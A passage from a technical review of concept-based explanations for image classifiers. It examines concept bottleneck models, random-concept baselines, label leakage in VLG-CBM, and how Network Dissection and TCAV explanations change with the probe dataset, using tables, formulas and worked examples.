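The filter favors pictures in which the new attribute is easy to see. It probably removed pictures with a faint or partial change, because InternVL would have answered less confidently about them. A poor picture is therefore unlikely to explain why a CBM misses a yellow crown in SUB. The filter also removed 654 of the 1,485 pairs, probably including many of the hardest changes. People and models would probably both score lower on a random sample of the generated pictures.

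However, the filter checks only the attribute, so a picture can pass if it shows a perfect yellow crown on a bird that no longer looks like a blue jay. Volunteers judged more than half the pictures true to the species for 27 of the 33 species, but more than 90% for only ten. Bader and colleagues reply that the species need not be exact as long as the new attribute is present. That is reasonable for measuring whether a model detects the attribute. But when the bird no longer resembles the original species, a model's failure is weaker evidence that it recognised that species and predicted its usual attributes. Other attributes may also have changed along with the intended one.

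Filtering the pictures with one model could also favour other models that make similar mistakes, and this concern is greatest for the vision-language models. Repeating the test on pictures that InternVL classified correctly but with lower confidence, or on pictures chosen by people, would show how much the filter affects the results.

### Invented birds with known parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses simple computer-drawn birds assembled from 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 feet, 9 tails and 6 wings. These parts can be combined in 2,592 ways, and 50 randomly chosen combinations serve as the species. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, with varied backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. Because a program draws every bird, researchers know exactly which parts are present and can redraw the same scene with one part removed or replaced.

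Redrawing also avoids a problem with the occlusion tests, whose black boxes and blurred patches look unlike anything in the training data. The FunnyBirds training set includes birds with missing parts, and every species that fits the remaining parts counts as a correct answer. A model has therefore been trained on birds without beaks before it is tested on one.

Hesse and colleagues measured each part's importance to the model by removing the part and recording how far the score for the species fell. They know exactly which parts are in each picture, but they describe the importance values as estimates, because testing one part at a time assumes that the model treats the parts separately. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, removing just one may change nothing, although the model uses both.

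They also checked 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet matched to its prototypes. Only 51% showed a part that also appeared in the prototype, and 26.3% didn't touch any of the five kinds of part. This agrees with ProtoPNet's poor consistency on CUB, where researchers can only check whether patches contain marked points.

FunnyBirds requires training new models, whereas SUB can test models already trained on CUB. Its drawings are also much simpler than photographs. Hesse and colleagues tried realistic backgrounds and textures, but left them out because the models learned to ignore them and the results hardly changed. They still recommend testing explanation methods on natural images as well.

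### New combinations of familiar parts

In *What You See Is What You Certify*, Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with FunnyBirds that addresses two of the doubts about SUB. They trained models on 40 of the 50 species and tested them on the other ten. Every bird part in the test pictures also appeared in training, and the same program drew all the pictures, so a failure can't be due to unfamiliar parts or an unfamiliar picture style.

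The models predicted the parts, and a program searched for species with exactly those parts. If only one species matched, the program accepted it as the answer, and otherwise it gave none. The table shows how often accepted answers were wrong for the ten new species. In the last column, the models learned only from labels for visible parts and could make predictions only about parts that a separate detector had found.

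| Model | Wrong answers, usual training | Wrong answers, visible parts only |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Joint CBM | 93.3% | 60.1% |
| One network per part, sees the whole picture | 33.0% | 5.6% |
| One network per part, sees only that part | 0.4% | 0.5% |

(The model in the last row learned only from visible parts in both columns.)

The joint CBM identified 94–99% of each kind of part correctly on familiar species. On new species, its accuracy fell to 26% for tails, 72% for beaks, 77% for eyes and 81% for wings. The networks that saw only one part stayed above 98%, even though they had trained on the same 40 combinations. A small number of combinations therefore isn't enough to cause the failure. It causes the failure when a model can also see the rest of the bird and use it to guess the part. Such guessing works well in training only because so few combinations occur there,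 so memorised species and too few combinations are parts of the same explanation.

The last column matters for CUB because its voted labels also describe hidden parts. A model that learns to infer a hidden tail from the head may still rely on the head when the tail is visible.

Ngo and colleagues also measured this kind of guessing directly. Let $\tilde{a}_j(a_i)$ be the version of part $j$ that most often accompanied part $i$ in training, in test pictures where the bird actually has a different version, and let $\hat{a}_j$ be the model's answer. Then

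$$\lambda_{j\leftarrow i}=P\big(\hat{a}_j=\tilde{a}_j(a_i)\big)-P\big(\hat{a}_j=\tilde{a}_j(a_i)\mid i\text{ hidden}\big).$$

Suppose beak 2 usually came with tail 7 in training, but a test bird has beak 2 and tail 4. If a model wrongly answers "tail 7" in 14% of such pictures, and in 8% when the beak is hidden, $\lambda$ is the difference, 0.06. The average $\lambda$ was 0.055 for the joint CBM and −0.004 for the networks that saw one part. An effect this small can't account for a fall in tail accuracy to 26%. $\lambda$ may be small because the model guesses from several parts together, so hiding one changes little. The comparison between whole pictures and single parts is therefore stronger evidence than $\lambda$.

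Restricting networks to one part helped much less on real images. For CUB species left out of training, networks that read separate regions gave wrong accepted answers about 10 percentage points less often than a model that combined features from the same regions. On photographs of traffic signs, the error rate fell only from 99.8% to 67%, and most of the remaining errors were misread pictograms. Shortcuts between parts may therefore explain most of the failure on simple drawings, but real images add other difficulties.

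### Changing the background instead

TravelingBirds is a version of CUB that shuffles the backgrounds and leaves the birds unchanged. In one example from Koh and colleagues, the black-billed cuckoo appears on a forest path in training and in a coffee shop at test time.

Species accuracy was lower than on ordinary CUB photographs by 45 percentage points for the standard network, 28 for the joint CBM and 24 for the independent CBM, which suggests that the CBMs relied less on the background.

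But swapping backgrounds can't show whether a model predicts each concept from the part it names. The cuckoo in the coffee shop still has all the attributes of a cuckoo, so a model that recognised the species from the head and predicted that species' usual attributes would get every concept right. The number of concept errors doesn't show this either. The joint CBM gets about 3.5 of the 112 concepts wrong per ordinary photograph and 7.7 with swapped backgrounds, which is 16 to 17 concept errors per misidentified bird in both cases. A model that chose the wrong species and then predicted its attributes would produce this pattern, but so would one that misread the parts and chose the wrong species as a result.

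## What can ImageNet show about named concepts when it has no attribute labels?

ImageNet can show that a model classifies well using scores named after concepts. It can't show that the scores measure those concepts, because its images aren't labelled for most of them. Accuracy alone is weak evidence of this, since a classifier can do just as well with enough random scores. Named concepts do beat random ones on ImageNet when each decision can use only a few, but in one prominent method the advantage may come from labels that reveal the class.

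### Concept models without human labels

To build a CBM on ImageNet, researchers replace the human labellers with other models. A language model lists visible properties of each class, an image-text model such as CLIP scores how well each property fits a photograph, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from these scores.

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, describe an early system of this kind, LaBo. They collected 500 sentences about each class from the language model GPT-3, used another model to split them into short phrases, and removed the class names. LaBo then picks the same number of phrases for each class, partly by how sharply a phrase separates the classes. If $p_y$ is class $y$'s share of a phrase's total match with all the classes, the phrase gets the value

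$$D=\sum_y p_y\log p_y .$$

With two classes, a phrase that fits both equally scores −0.69 and one that splits 90 to 10 scores −0.33, so LaBo ranks the second higher. Another term favours a varied set of phrases. Selecting phrases that separate classes sharply helps accuracy, but any phrase that CLIP associates with one class scores well, whether CLIP responds to the property in the phrase or to the whole animal.

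Accuracy was the main evidence that LaBo worked. With all the training images, LaBo averaged 85.7% over 11 datasets, including ImageNet and CUB, compared with 87.4% for a linear probe on CLIP's features. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% and the probe 51.7%. Yang and colleagues also report that people found the phrases largely understandable, visual and factual.

The one-image result is probably better evidence than the higher figure that the phrases describe their classes. LaBo starts with larger weights between each class and the phrases GPT-3 wrote for it, which helps only if those phrases describe the class. With thousands of images, the linear layer could learn good weights for almost any phrases.

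The label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) can start from any trained image network, not only CLIP. For each phrase, it learns a weighted sum of the network's features that rises and falls with CLIP's score for that phrase across the training images. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) point out in *VLG-CBM* that some of its phrases, such as "loud music", don't describe anything visible.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows a label-free CBM's explanation for one ImageNet picture that it correctly classified as "bridegroom". The largest contributions came from "a wedding" (4.34), "waiting at the altar" (0.55) and "groom" (0.35). ImageNet has no attribute labels for weddings or altars, so nobody can compute how often those scores are right. "Groom" is another name for the class itself.

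### Why random concepts can be accurate

Srivastava and colleagues proved that a model can classify well even if its concepts mean nothing. Suppose a network represents each image as $d$ numbers, its features $z$, and an ordinary linear classifier computes a class score $f(z)=w^\top z+b$. A concept model instead computes $k$ concept scores, $W_c z$, each a weighted sum of the features, and then uses a second linear layer to compute the class score from them.

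In the theorem, every weight in $W_c$ is a random draw from a normal distribution. Let $E(k)$ be the average squared difference between the original class score and the best imitation that the second layer can produce from the random scores. Then

$$E(k)\le\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 & \text{if } k<d\\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } k\ge d\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. The upper limit on the error falls in a straight line as $k$ grows and reaches zero when there are as many random concepts as features.

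A case with two features shows why. Let the original class score be $2z_1-z_2$, and suppose the random draws give a "pizza" score of $z_1+z_2$ and an "umbrella" score of $z_1-z_2$. Then

$$0.5\times\text{pizza}+1.5\times\text{umbrella}=2z_1-z_2,$$

so the second layer reproduces the original classifier exactly. With only the pizza score, it could reproduce just the part of $w$ that points in the pizza direction. In general, $k$ random directions capture on average a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$, which leaves the $1-k/d$ in the formula.

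ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, has 2,048 features.

| Random concepts | Limit on the error, as a share of its value with no concepts |
|---|---|
| 256 | 87.5% |
| 1,024 | 50% |
| 2,048 | 0% |
| 4,523 | 0% |

The last row is the size of the label-free CBM's ImageNet vocabulary in the comparison by De Santis and colleagues. With that many concepts and no limit on their use, random scores could match the original network's accuracy, so we could learn little about a label-free CBM's phrases from its accuracy.

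The theorem limits the error in class scores, not the loss of accuracy. Accuracy with 1,024 random concepts could still be close to the original, because a prediction is correct whenever the right class has the highest score. The proof also assumes that the second layer can use any weights. LaBo forces its weights to be positive, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, even though using one phrase per ImageNet class would already give it more phrases than the 768 features of its CLIP model.

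Fewer random concepts can be enough if the features vary in fewer than $d$ independent directions. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that if all the features lie in a flat space of $m$ dimensions, $m$ random concepts are enough to reconstruct them exactly. For example, if ResNet-50's 2,048 features varied in only 200 directions, 200 random concepts would be enough. Real features probably lie near a curved surface. Random scores can still preserve its geometry, but the class predictor may need to be more complex than a linear layer to use it.

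### Limiting the concepts behind each decision

The usual remedy is to let each class depend on only a few concepts. Srivastava and colleagues define the number of effective concepts (NEC) as the average number of non-zero weights per class,

$$\mathrm{NEC}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[(W_F)_{ij}\neq 0\right],$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $W_F$ holds the weights from concepts to classes. They train the last layer with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, then delete the smallest remaining ones until the average is exactly five, say. Five random directions can reproduce very little of a classifier with 2,048 features, although the model does get to choose the most useful five from a large pool.

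"VLG-CBM: Training Concept Bottleneck Models with Vision-Language Guidance" compared random concepts with the label-free CBM and with VLG-CBM. The random layers had 4,096 concepts for ImageNet and 512 for CUB, enough to copy the original classifier if there were no limit on the number of concepts used per class.

| Concepts | ImageNet, 5 per class | ImageNet, average of 5 to 30 | CUB, 5 per class | CUB, average of 5 to 30 |
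|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.5% | 62.0% | 68.9% | 73.4% |
| Label-free CBM | 60.3% | 67.9% | 53.5% | 69.1% |
| VLG-CBM | 73.2% | 74.0% | 75.8% | 75.8% |

The limit separates named concepts from random ones on ImageNet but hardly does so on CUB. There, five random concepts per species beat the label-free CBM by 15 points and come within eight points of the original network's 76.7% accuracy. This makes it hard to accept, for this CUB network, Srivastava and colleagues' conclusion that a limit of five keeps leakage under control.

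Random concepts did well on CUB partly because the network had already learned CUB's species, so its features were arranged to tell them apart. With CLIP's features, five random concepts reached only 25.4% on CUB and 18.0% on ImageNet. But the ImageNet network had also learned its classes, and random concepts still did much worse there than on CUB, probably because separating 1,000 classes takes more information than separating 200. That would make ImageNet the stricter test, even though it lacks attribute labels.

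Showing users the five largest contributions isn't a substitute for training with a limit on the number of weights per class. Srivastava and colleagues took models trained on CUB without such a limit and kept only the five largest weights for each species. This changed 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's.

A fixed number of weights per class can be too strict. ImageNet's pineapple class, for example, includes both peeled pineapples and pineapples in a field, which need different concepts. De Santis and colleagues therefore propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which is the smallest number of concepts that supply at least 95% of the total contribution to a class score, averaged over images and classes. A concept's contribution is the absolute value of its score times its weight.

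They used this count to test their own model, M-CBM, which takes its concepts from the image network itself. M-CBM finds candidate concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the features as a few active units from a large dictionary. The language model GPT-4.1 then names each unit and labels about 1,000 images for it. For the same picture of a bridegroom, M-CBM gave these contributions.

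| Concept | Contribution | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet | 4.07 | 42% |
| Group of people in celebratory or formal attire | 2.06 | 63% |
| Men's suit jacket with dress shirt and necktie | 1.62 | 80% |
| Wedding dress bodice and upper skirt | 1.27 | 93% |
| Standing person in formal or distinctive clothing | 0.46 | 97% |
| All 2,643 others | 0.26 | 100% |

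Five concepts account for more than 95% of this decision, if positive and negative contributions among the others don't cancel. The explanation is short, but its main evidence for the label "bridegroom" is the presence of a bride. With an average of five contributing concepts, M-CBM reached 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 62.2% for the label-free CBM and 76.2% for the original network.

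### Nonsense names that still predict the class

Limiting the number of concepts doesn't work if a single concept can reveal the class, and VLG-CBM's labelling method makes that easy. A language model lists concepts for each class, and the object detector Grounding DINO searches each training image for the concepts on its own class's list. Each concept it finds is labelled "present" for that image. It never searches a crow photograph for a concept that is only on the sparrow's list, so that concept is labelled "absent" for every crow.

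De Santis and colleagues tested the consequences on CUB by replacing every concept with a nonsense phrase such as "bird pizza". If "bird pizza" is on the crow's list, the detector searches for it only in crow photographs and often draws a box around something, perhaps because the phrase contains "bird". A network trained on these labels therefore learns to recognise crows, whatever the phrase means. Using these phrases, VLG-CBM came close to the original network's 76.7% accuracy with an average of only 1.5 contributing concepts.

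The detector then searched every image for every concept. Accuracy dropped substantially for both real and random names, and the real names were only slightly better when few concepts contributed. M-CBM was clearly more accurate with real names than with random words when three to five concepts contributed, but about equally accurate with either when ten or more did.

In the original results, VLG-CBM is about as accurate with five concepts as it is on average with 5 to 30, both on CUB (75.8% in each case) and on ImageNet (73.2% and 74.0%). If concepts carry limited information, allowing more of them should improve accuracy, as it does for the label-free CBM. VLG-CBM's 32-point lead over random concepts on ImageNet may therefore come largely from labels that depend on the class. The comparison with random concepts couldn't test for this, because the random layers never went through the labelling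 step. The nonsense names could, but De Santis and colleagues tried them only on CUB. They estimate that labelling ImageNet with the detector regardless of class would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

The label-free CBM's 19-point lead over random concepts on ImageNet is easier to attribute to its phrases, because CLIP scores every phrase on every image. The lead might still shrink if the comparison used random words. CLIP has learned what "pizza" looks like, so even an irrelevant word gives a more useful direction than a random one.

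Another experiment by De Santis and colleagues suggests that accuracy depends more on the quality of concept labels on ImageNet than on CUB. They replaced GPT-4.1 with an openly available model, InternVL3.5, to name and label the concepts. The new concepts were much harder to predict, with AUC (out of 100) falling from 90 to 74 on CUB and from 89 to 71 on ImageNet. Class accuracy at five contributing concepts fell by 2.3 points on CUB but by 15.4 on ImageNet. They also suggest that CUB may be more prone to leakage because its classes take less information to separate. Both vocabularies shrank by about a third, so poorer labels may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

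### Taking the concept scores at face value

Schmalwasser and colleagues made a similar comparison for post-hoc CBMs. They gave the added concept layer fixed random weights and trained only the class predictor. On CUB and on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, models with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random concepts. The named concepts came from an existing labelled dataset, a database of general knowledge and a GPT-3 model. Schmalwasser and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on ImageNet. The results of Srivastava and colleagues suggest the gap might be larger there if each class could use only a few concepts.

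To check the concepts themselves, they used Elements, a set of simple drawings with known shapes, colours and textures. They compared a trained class predictor with a fixed rule that, for example, classes an object as a red striped square only if the model scores it as red, striped and square. Guessing among the 36 classes would be right 2.8% of the time.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
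|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor is nearly perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to tell which models get the concepts wrong. Grounding DINO's labels produce scores that are almost useless under the fixed rule. Concept accuracy is also a poor guide, because DINOv3 has much lower concept accuracy than Grounding DINO but its scores work far better under the rule. A badly placed cut-off between "present" and "absent" could explain this mismatch.

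Random mistakes did little harm because they don't push a concept in any consistent direction. Mistakes that follow the picture's content do. If a labelling model reports "boat" whenever it sees water, the concept layer learns to detect water. (Random noise was far more damaging when Park and colleagues trained whole networks on CUB, but here only a linear layer had to learn from the labels.)

These figures don't transfer directly to ImageNet. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's errors to the difference between the photographs it learned from and plain shapes on a white background, so it would probably do better on ImageNet. It is hard to say how much better, because the fixed rule needs true concept labels, which ImageNet lacks.

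### What a claim about named concepts needs

The experiments above suggest four controls for anyone who claims that an ImageNet model classifies by named concepts.

| Control | Problem it can reveal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Random concept layer of the same size, with the same limit per decision | Any set of scores would be accurate enough | On ImageNet, named concepts are clearly better at five per class |
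| Random names put through the same labelling process | The labels give away the class | On CUB, VLG-CBM fails |
| Labelling that ignores the image's class | The labelling process adds class information | The label-free CBM and M-CBM label this way; VLG-CBM doesn't |
| Comparison with people's labels | The scores don't match the pictures | Standard ImageNet has no such labels |

Results at several limits are more useful than one figure, since M-CBM's advantage over random words depends on how many concepts contribute.

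In the last row, another model's labels can't replace people's. M-CBM's AUC of 89 on ImageNet measures agreement with GPT-4.1's labels. As De Santis and colleagues acknowledge, this shows that the concepts are learnable and consistent, but not that they are right. When they compared GPT-4.1's labels with CUB's noisy attribute labels, the two agreed 69% of the time when the model was given 25 images at once and 74% when it was given one at a time. Labelling ImageNet one image at a time would have cost about $9,250 instead of $370.

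People could label only a sample of the images and concepts. Judging 50 images for each of 100 randomly chosen concepts would take 5,000 answers per person, and several people could answer each question. The sample should include both high-scoring and low-scoring images from the same class, because otherwise a score that only tracks the class could still look accurate.

### Labels that researchers have added to ImageNet

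Later labels make some of these checks possible. ReImageNet's boxes are useful for concepts that are themselves ImageNet classes. To test a "keyboard" score, a researcher can compare "computer mouse" images that have a keyboard box with those that don't. A score that depends only on the class would be about equally high in both groups, so a clear difference would be evidence that the score responds to the keyboard or something that comes with it. Each class has only 50 validation images, so the researcher would need to combine results from many classes.

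ReImageNet also includes tags for some properties of the objects. Among the 31,448 images with one valid class, Volkov and colleagues count 1,931 whose only tag is for a crowd of similar objects, 410 for a toy, drawing or other imitation, 284 for an object identifiable only by reading text, and 228 for a reflection. A separate tag marks objects that people notice immediately. The annotators introduced some tags partway through, and tags are still being added in the second round of checking, so an image without a tag may still have the property.

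EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, correctly classified 82.0% of images with the text tag, compared with 88.8% of all single-class images. The accuracy of SigLIP2, which learned from images paired with text, rose from 89.1% on all single-class images to 96.5% on those with the text tag. This fits the claim that SigLIP2 uses printed words, but images with text may differ in other ways, so erasing the words from the same images would be a more direct test. The reflection tag covers only 228 images, so a drop of two or three points could easily be chance.

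Other additions to ImageNet label different properties. ImageNet-X (Idrissi et al., 2022) marks how an image differs from typical images of its class, for instance in pose, background or pattern. It can show that a network fails on unusual patterns, but the label "unusual pattern" doesn't specify whether the object has stripes. Hard ImageNet (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) outlines objects that tend to appear with strong misleading cues. PartImageNet, which Huang and colleagues used to test their prototypes, outlines body parts and other components.

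| Claim | Labels that could test it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The "keyboard" score detects keyboards | ReImageNet's class boxes | Small keyboards that annotators didn't mark |
| The network distinguishes toys from real objects | ReImageNet's imitation tag | Which visible cue it uses |
| The "tail" score depends on the tail | PartImageNet's outlines | The tail's colour or pattern |
| The network uses the object and not its surroundings | Hard ImageNet's outlines | Which property of the object matters |
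| The "striped" score detects stripes | ImageNet's small attribute set | Most classes and images |
| The "waiting at the altar" score is right | None of these | Everything |

The small attribute set is the only one in the table that names patterns and colours directly, but the choice of category still matters. Nearly every zebra is striped, so a high "striped" score on zebras could come from recognising the animal, as with the voted labels in CUB. A category such as shirts allows a much better test because only some shirts have stripes.

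## Do explanations change when the labelled images used to produce them change?

Explanations often change with the labelled images, sometimes completely. In the best-known test, researchers explained one trained network twice, using the same method but a different photo collection each time. About half of the units they compared received a clearly different name the second time.

A probe dataset is a set of images with concept labels that a researcher runs through a trained network to find out what its parts respond to. ImageNet lacks such labels, so the names in an explanation of a network trained on it usually come from images the network never saw in training.

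### Matching a unit to a labelled region

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matches single units in image networks, including networks trained on ImageNet, to named concepts by comparing where a unit is active with where a concept appears. The images for this comparison come from Broden, a dataset that merges five collections and covers nearly 1,200 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them outlined pixel by pixel.

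For each unit $k$, the method runs all of Broden through the network and finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. The positions above that level are the unit's active region, $M_k(x)$, in image $x$. With $L_c(x)$ as the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is the overlap of the two regions divided by their combined area, summed over the images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

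If a unit is active on 100 pixels, a lamp covers 400, and 60 pixels are in both areas, the score is 60/440, or about 0.14. The unit is labelled with its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04.

That is a low bar, since two regions of equal size can reach it while sharing less than 8% of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even the best units shown reach only 30%. However, the low threshold alone doesn't explain the matches. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of one layer, which loses no information, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. They also asked crowd workers to judge the names given to units in the top layer of a scene network. Among units that people could interpret, the workers found 71% of the method's names fitting, compared with 91% of names written by people.

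### Finding a direction for a concept

A network may also spread a concept over many units. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, therefore look for a direction. The researcher collects images of a concept, such as striped objects, along with some random images, and records one layer's activations for both. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets, and the concept activation vector (CAV), $v_C$, is the direction perpendicular to its boundary. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept in image $x$ is

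$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v_C ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the layer's activations and $h_k$ computes the class score from them. A positive value means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the score for, say, "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive value.

For a layer with two activations and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), an image with gradient (2, −1) has a sensitivity of 0.4 and counts towards the score, while one with gradient (1, −1) has a sensitivity of −0.2 and doesn't. If other concept images had produced the CAV (0.8, 0.6), the second image would have a sensitivity of 0.2 and would count too, although the two CAVs are nearly parallel.

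Any two sets of images will produce a vector, so the method repeats the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and keeps only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5. This guards against chance effects from the random images, but not against bias in the concept images. When the team sorted pictures of stripes by a vector learned from photographs of CEOs, the top three were pinstripes, so the vector probably reflected the suits in the photographs.

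### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much explanations depend on the probe dataset, the labelled images used to produce them. They explained a ResNet18 trained on Places365, rather than ImageNet, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Their two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), are both parts of Broden.

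Their simplest method predicts the network's answer from a weighted sum of the true concept labels, and favours sums with few concepts. These were the concepts with the largest weights for three of the classes.

| Scene class | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
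| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Network Dissection also named many units differently when the labelled images came from ADE20k rather than Pascal. Of the 123 units that had a name under both datasets, 60 had very different names according to the paper's main text, but 69 according to its appendix, which lists them. The rest had the same name or closely related ones, such as "plant" and "potted plant". One of the 69 was named "chair" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

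A unit might respond to both chairs and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues ruled this out as the main cause because only seven of the 69 units passed the 0.04 threshold for both of their names. I think the check is too weak for that conclusion, because the active region fills 0.5% of the probe dataset whatever the dataset contains.

Suppose a unit responds most strongly to horses and next to chairs, and its active region is the 0.5% of positions with the strongest responses. In a collection where horses fill 0.5% of all positions, the active region is exactly the horses. In a collection where horses fill 0.01% and chairs fill 5%, the active region contains the horses plus chairs covering another 0.49% of all positions.

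| | Score for "horse" | Score for "chair" | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many horses | 1.00 | 0.00 | horse |
| Few horses | 0.02 | 0.10 | chair |

This unit responds to both, yet it does not have two scores above 0.04 in either collection. The two collections also use different words for the same object. ADE20k's label for a bus is "autobus". Nine of the 69 units are named "bus" using Pascal, and all nine score 0.000 for "bus" on ADE20k, probably because nothing there has that label. Many of the conflicting names may therefore be partial descriptions of the same unit rather than errors, but a user who sees only one of them will still be misled.

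For CAVs, the team learned one vector per dataset for each of 32 common concepts. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.087 (the full list's figure; the main text says 0.078), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet the vectors recognised their concepts well on their own datasets, with an average AUC of 92.0 on ADE20k and 88.1 on Pascal. Part of the difference between the two vectors could be noise, since many directions can separate the same images. Comparing vectors from two halves of one dataset would show how much is noise. The team compared vectors rather than TCAV scores, so it is unclear how often a concept's importance to a class would have changed.

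Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed. To measure the mismatch with the training data, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the network's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the network's answers. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of answers on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, compared with the 100% the original layer would have scored. A CBM probed with CUB, its training dataset, reached 89.3%. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the training data, but this is hard for ImageNet because few datasets have concept labels.

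### How a missing label passes its weight to another concept

A good fit can produce a wrong explanation, as in this invented example. A network outputs "hockey arena" for every photograph that contains an ice rink and no others, and nothing else in the image affects its output. A probe dataset has 100 photographs with a rink, 80 of which also show a grandstand, and 100 without a rink, 10 of which show a grandstand.

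If the dataset labels both concepts, a weighted sum fitted by least squares gives the rink a weight of 1 and the grandstand a weight of 0. If the dataset labels only the grandstand, the grandstand's weight rises to 0.71. The network classifies 80 of the 90 photographs with a grandstand (89%) as "hockey arena", and 20 of the 110 without one (18%), and the weight is the difference between these two rates.

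| Probe dataset | Weight of ice rink | Weight of grandstand | Answers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labelled | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Rink unlabelled | none | 0.71 | 85% |
| Rink unlabelled, grandstands in half of each group | none | 0 | 50% |

The second explanation matches 85% of the network's answers but names a concept the network doesn't use. The third row shows that the weight comes from how often rinks and grandstands appear together in the probe dataset. A researcher could catch the mistake by covering the grandstand in a few photographs and seeing that the network's answer doesn't change.

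### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

An explanation that a network recognised a bathroom by its toilet implies that the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how easily a linear classifier could learn each concept from the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet18. They measured this with average precision, which is higher when the classifier ranks images with the concept above the others, and adjusted the scores to treat every concept and class as equally rare.

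| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, Places365 scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB attributes, CUB species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

They then took ten random scene classes and the five most important concepts for each, according to another explanation method, IBD. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, above all five of its concepts, which ranged from "toilet" at 39.9% to "screen door" at 9.6%.

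The CUB figures exaggerate the problem because the species score comes from a CBM trained on CUB, while the attribute score comes from a network trained only on ImageNet's classes. Koh and colleagues showed that a CBM trained on CUB predicts these attributes well. For scenes, using features from a network trained on Places365 made no significant difference, so the scene result is more reliable.

The adjustment for rarity also makes the classifiers look worse than they are. Suppose a classifier finds half of the birds with a trait and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If a fifth of birds have the trait, 71% of the flagged birds have it. If one in 200 birds has the trait, under 5% of the flagged birds have it. The adjustment is fair for comparing concepts with classes, but a score of 2.3% doesn't mean the classifier is useless.

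Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That rule seems too strict, because a network can combine concepts that it detects imperfectly. If it judges each of three independent concepts correctly 80% of the time and goes with the majority, it will identify the class correctly 89.6% of the time. The class is then easier than any of the concepts, even though the network relies only on them. Their objection to harder concepts still holds when the network can barely detect them.

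### Where the limit of 32 concepts comes from

The same paper reports a study in which 125 people recruited on Mechanical Turk guessed which of four scene classes the network had predicted for a photograph. Three groups first ticked the concepts they saw in the photograph, and the page used their ticks to compute a score for each class. A fourth group saw ten example photographs per class instead of concepts.

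| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Network's answer guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | not asked | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Seeing more concepts made people slower and less thorough but hardly affected their guesses. Concepts also gave little advantage over example photographs, even though the study used only photographs for which someone who identified every concept correctly would always have guessed right.

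The limit of 32 comes mainly from a separate question about preferences. People saw the tradeoff between simplicity and correctness for explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, while 6% chose 64. About 73% chose 16 or fewer, which if anything suggests a lower limit. Nobody had to work with more than 32 concepts, so the study didn't find a number at which performance breaks down. The usual CBM on CUB has 112 concepts. The participants weren't experts, as in the HIVE study of heat maps and prototypes, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

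### What newer studies add

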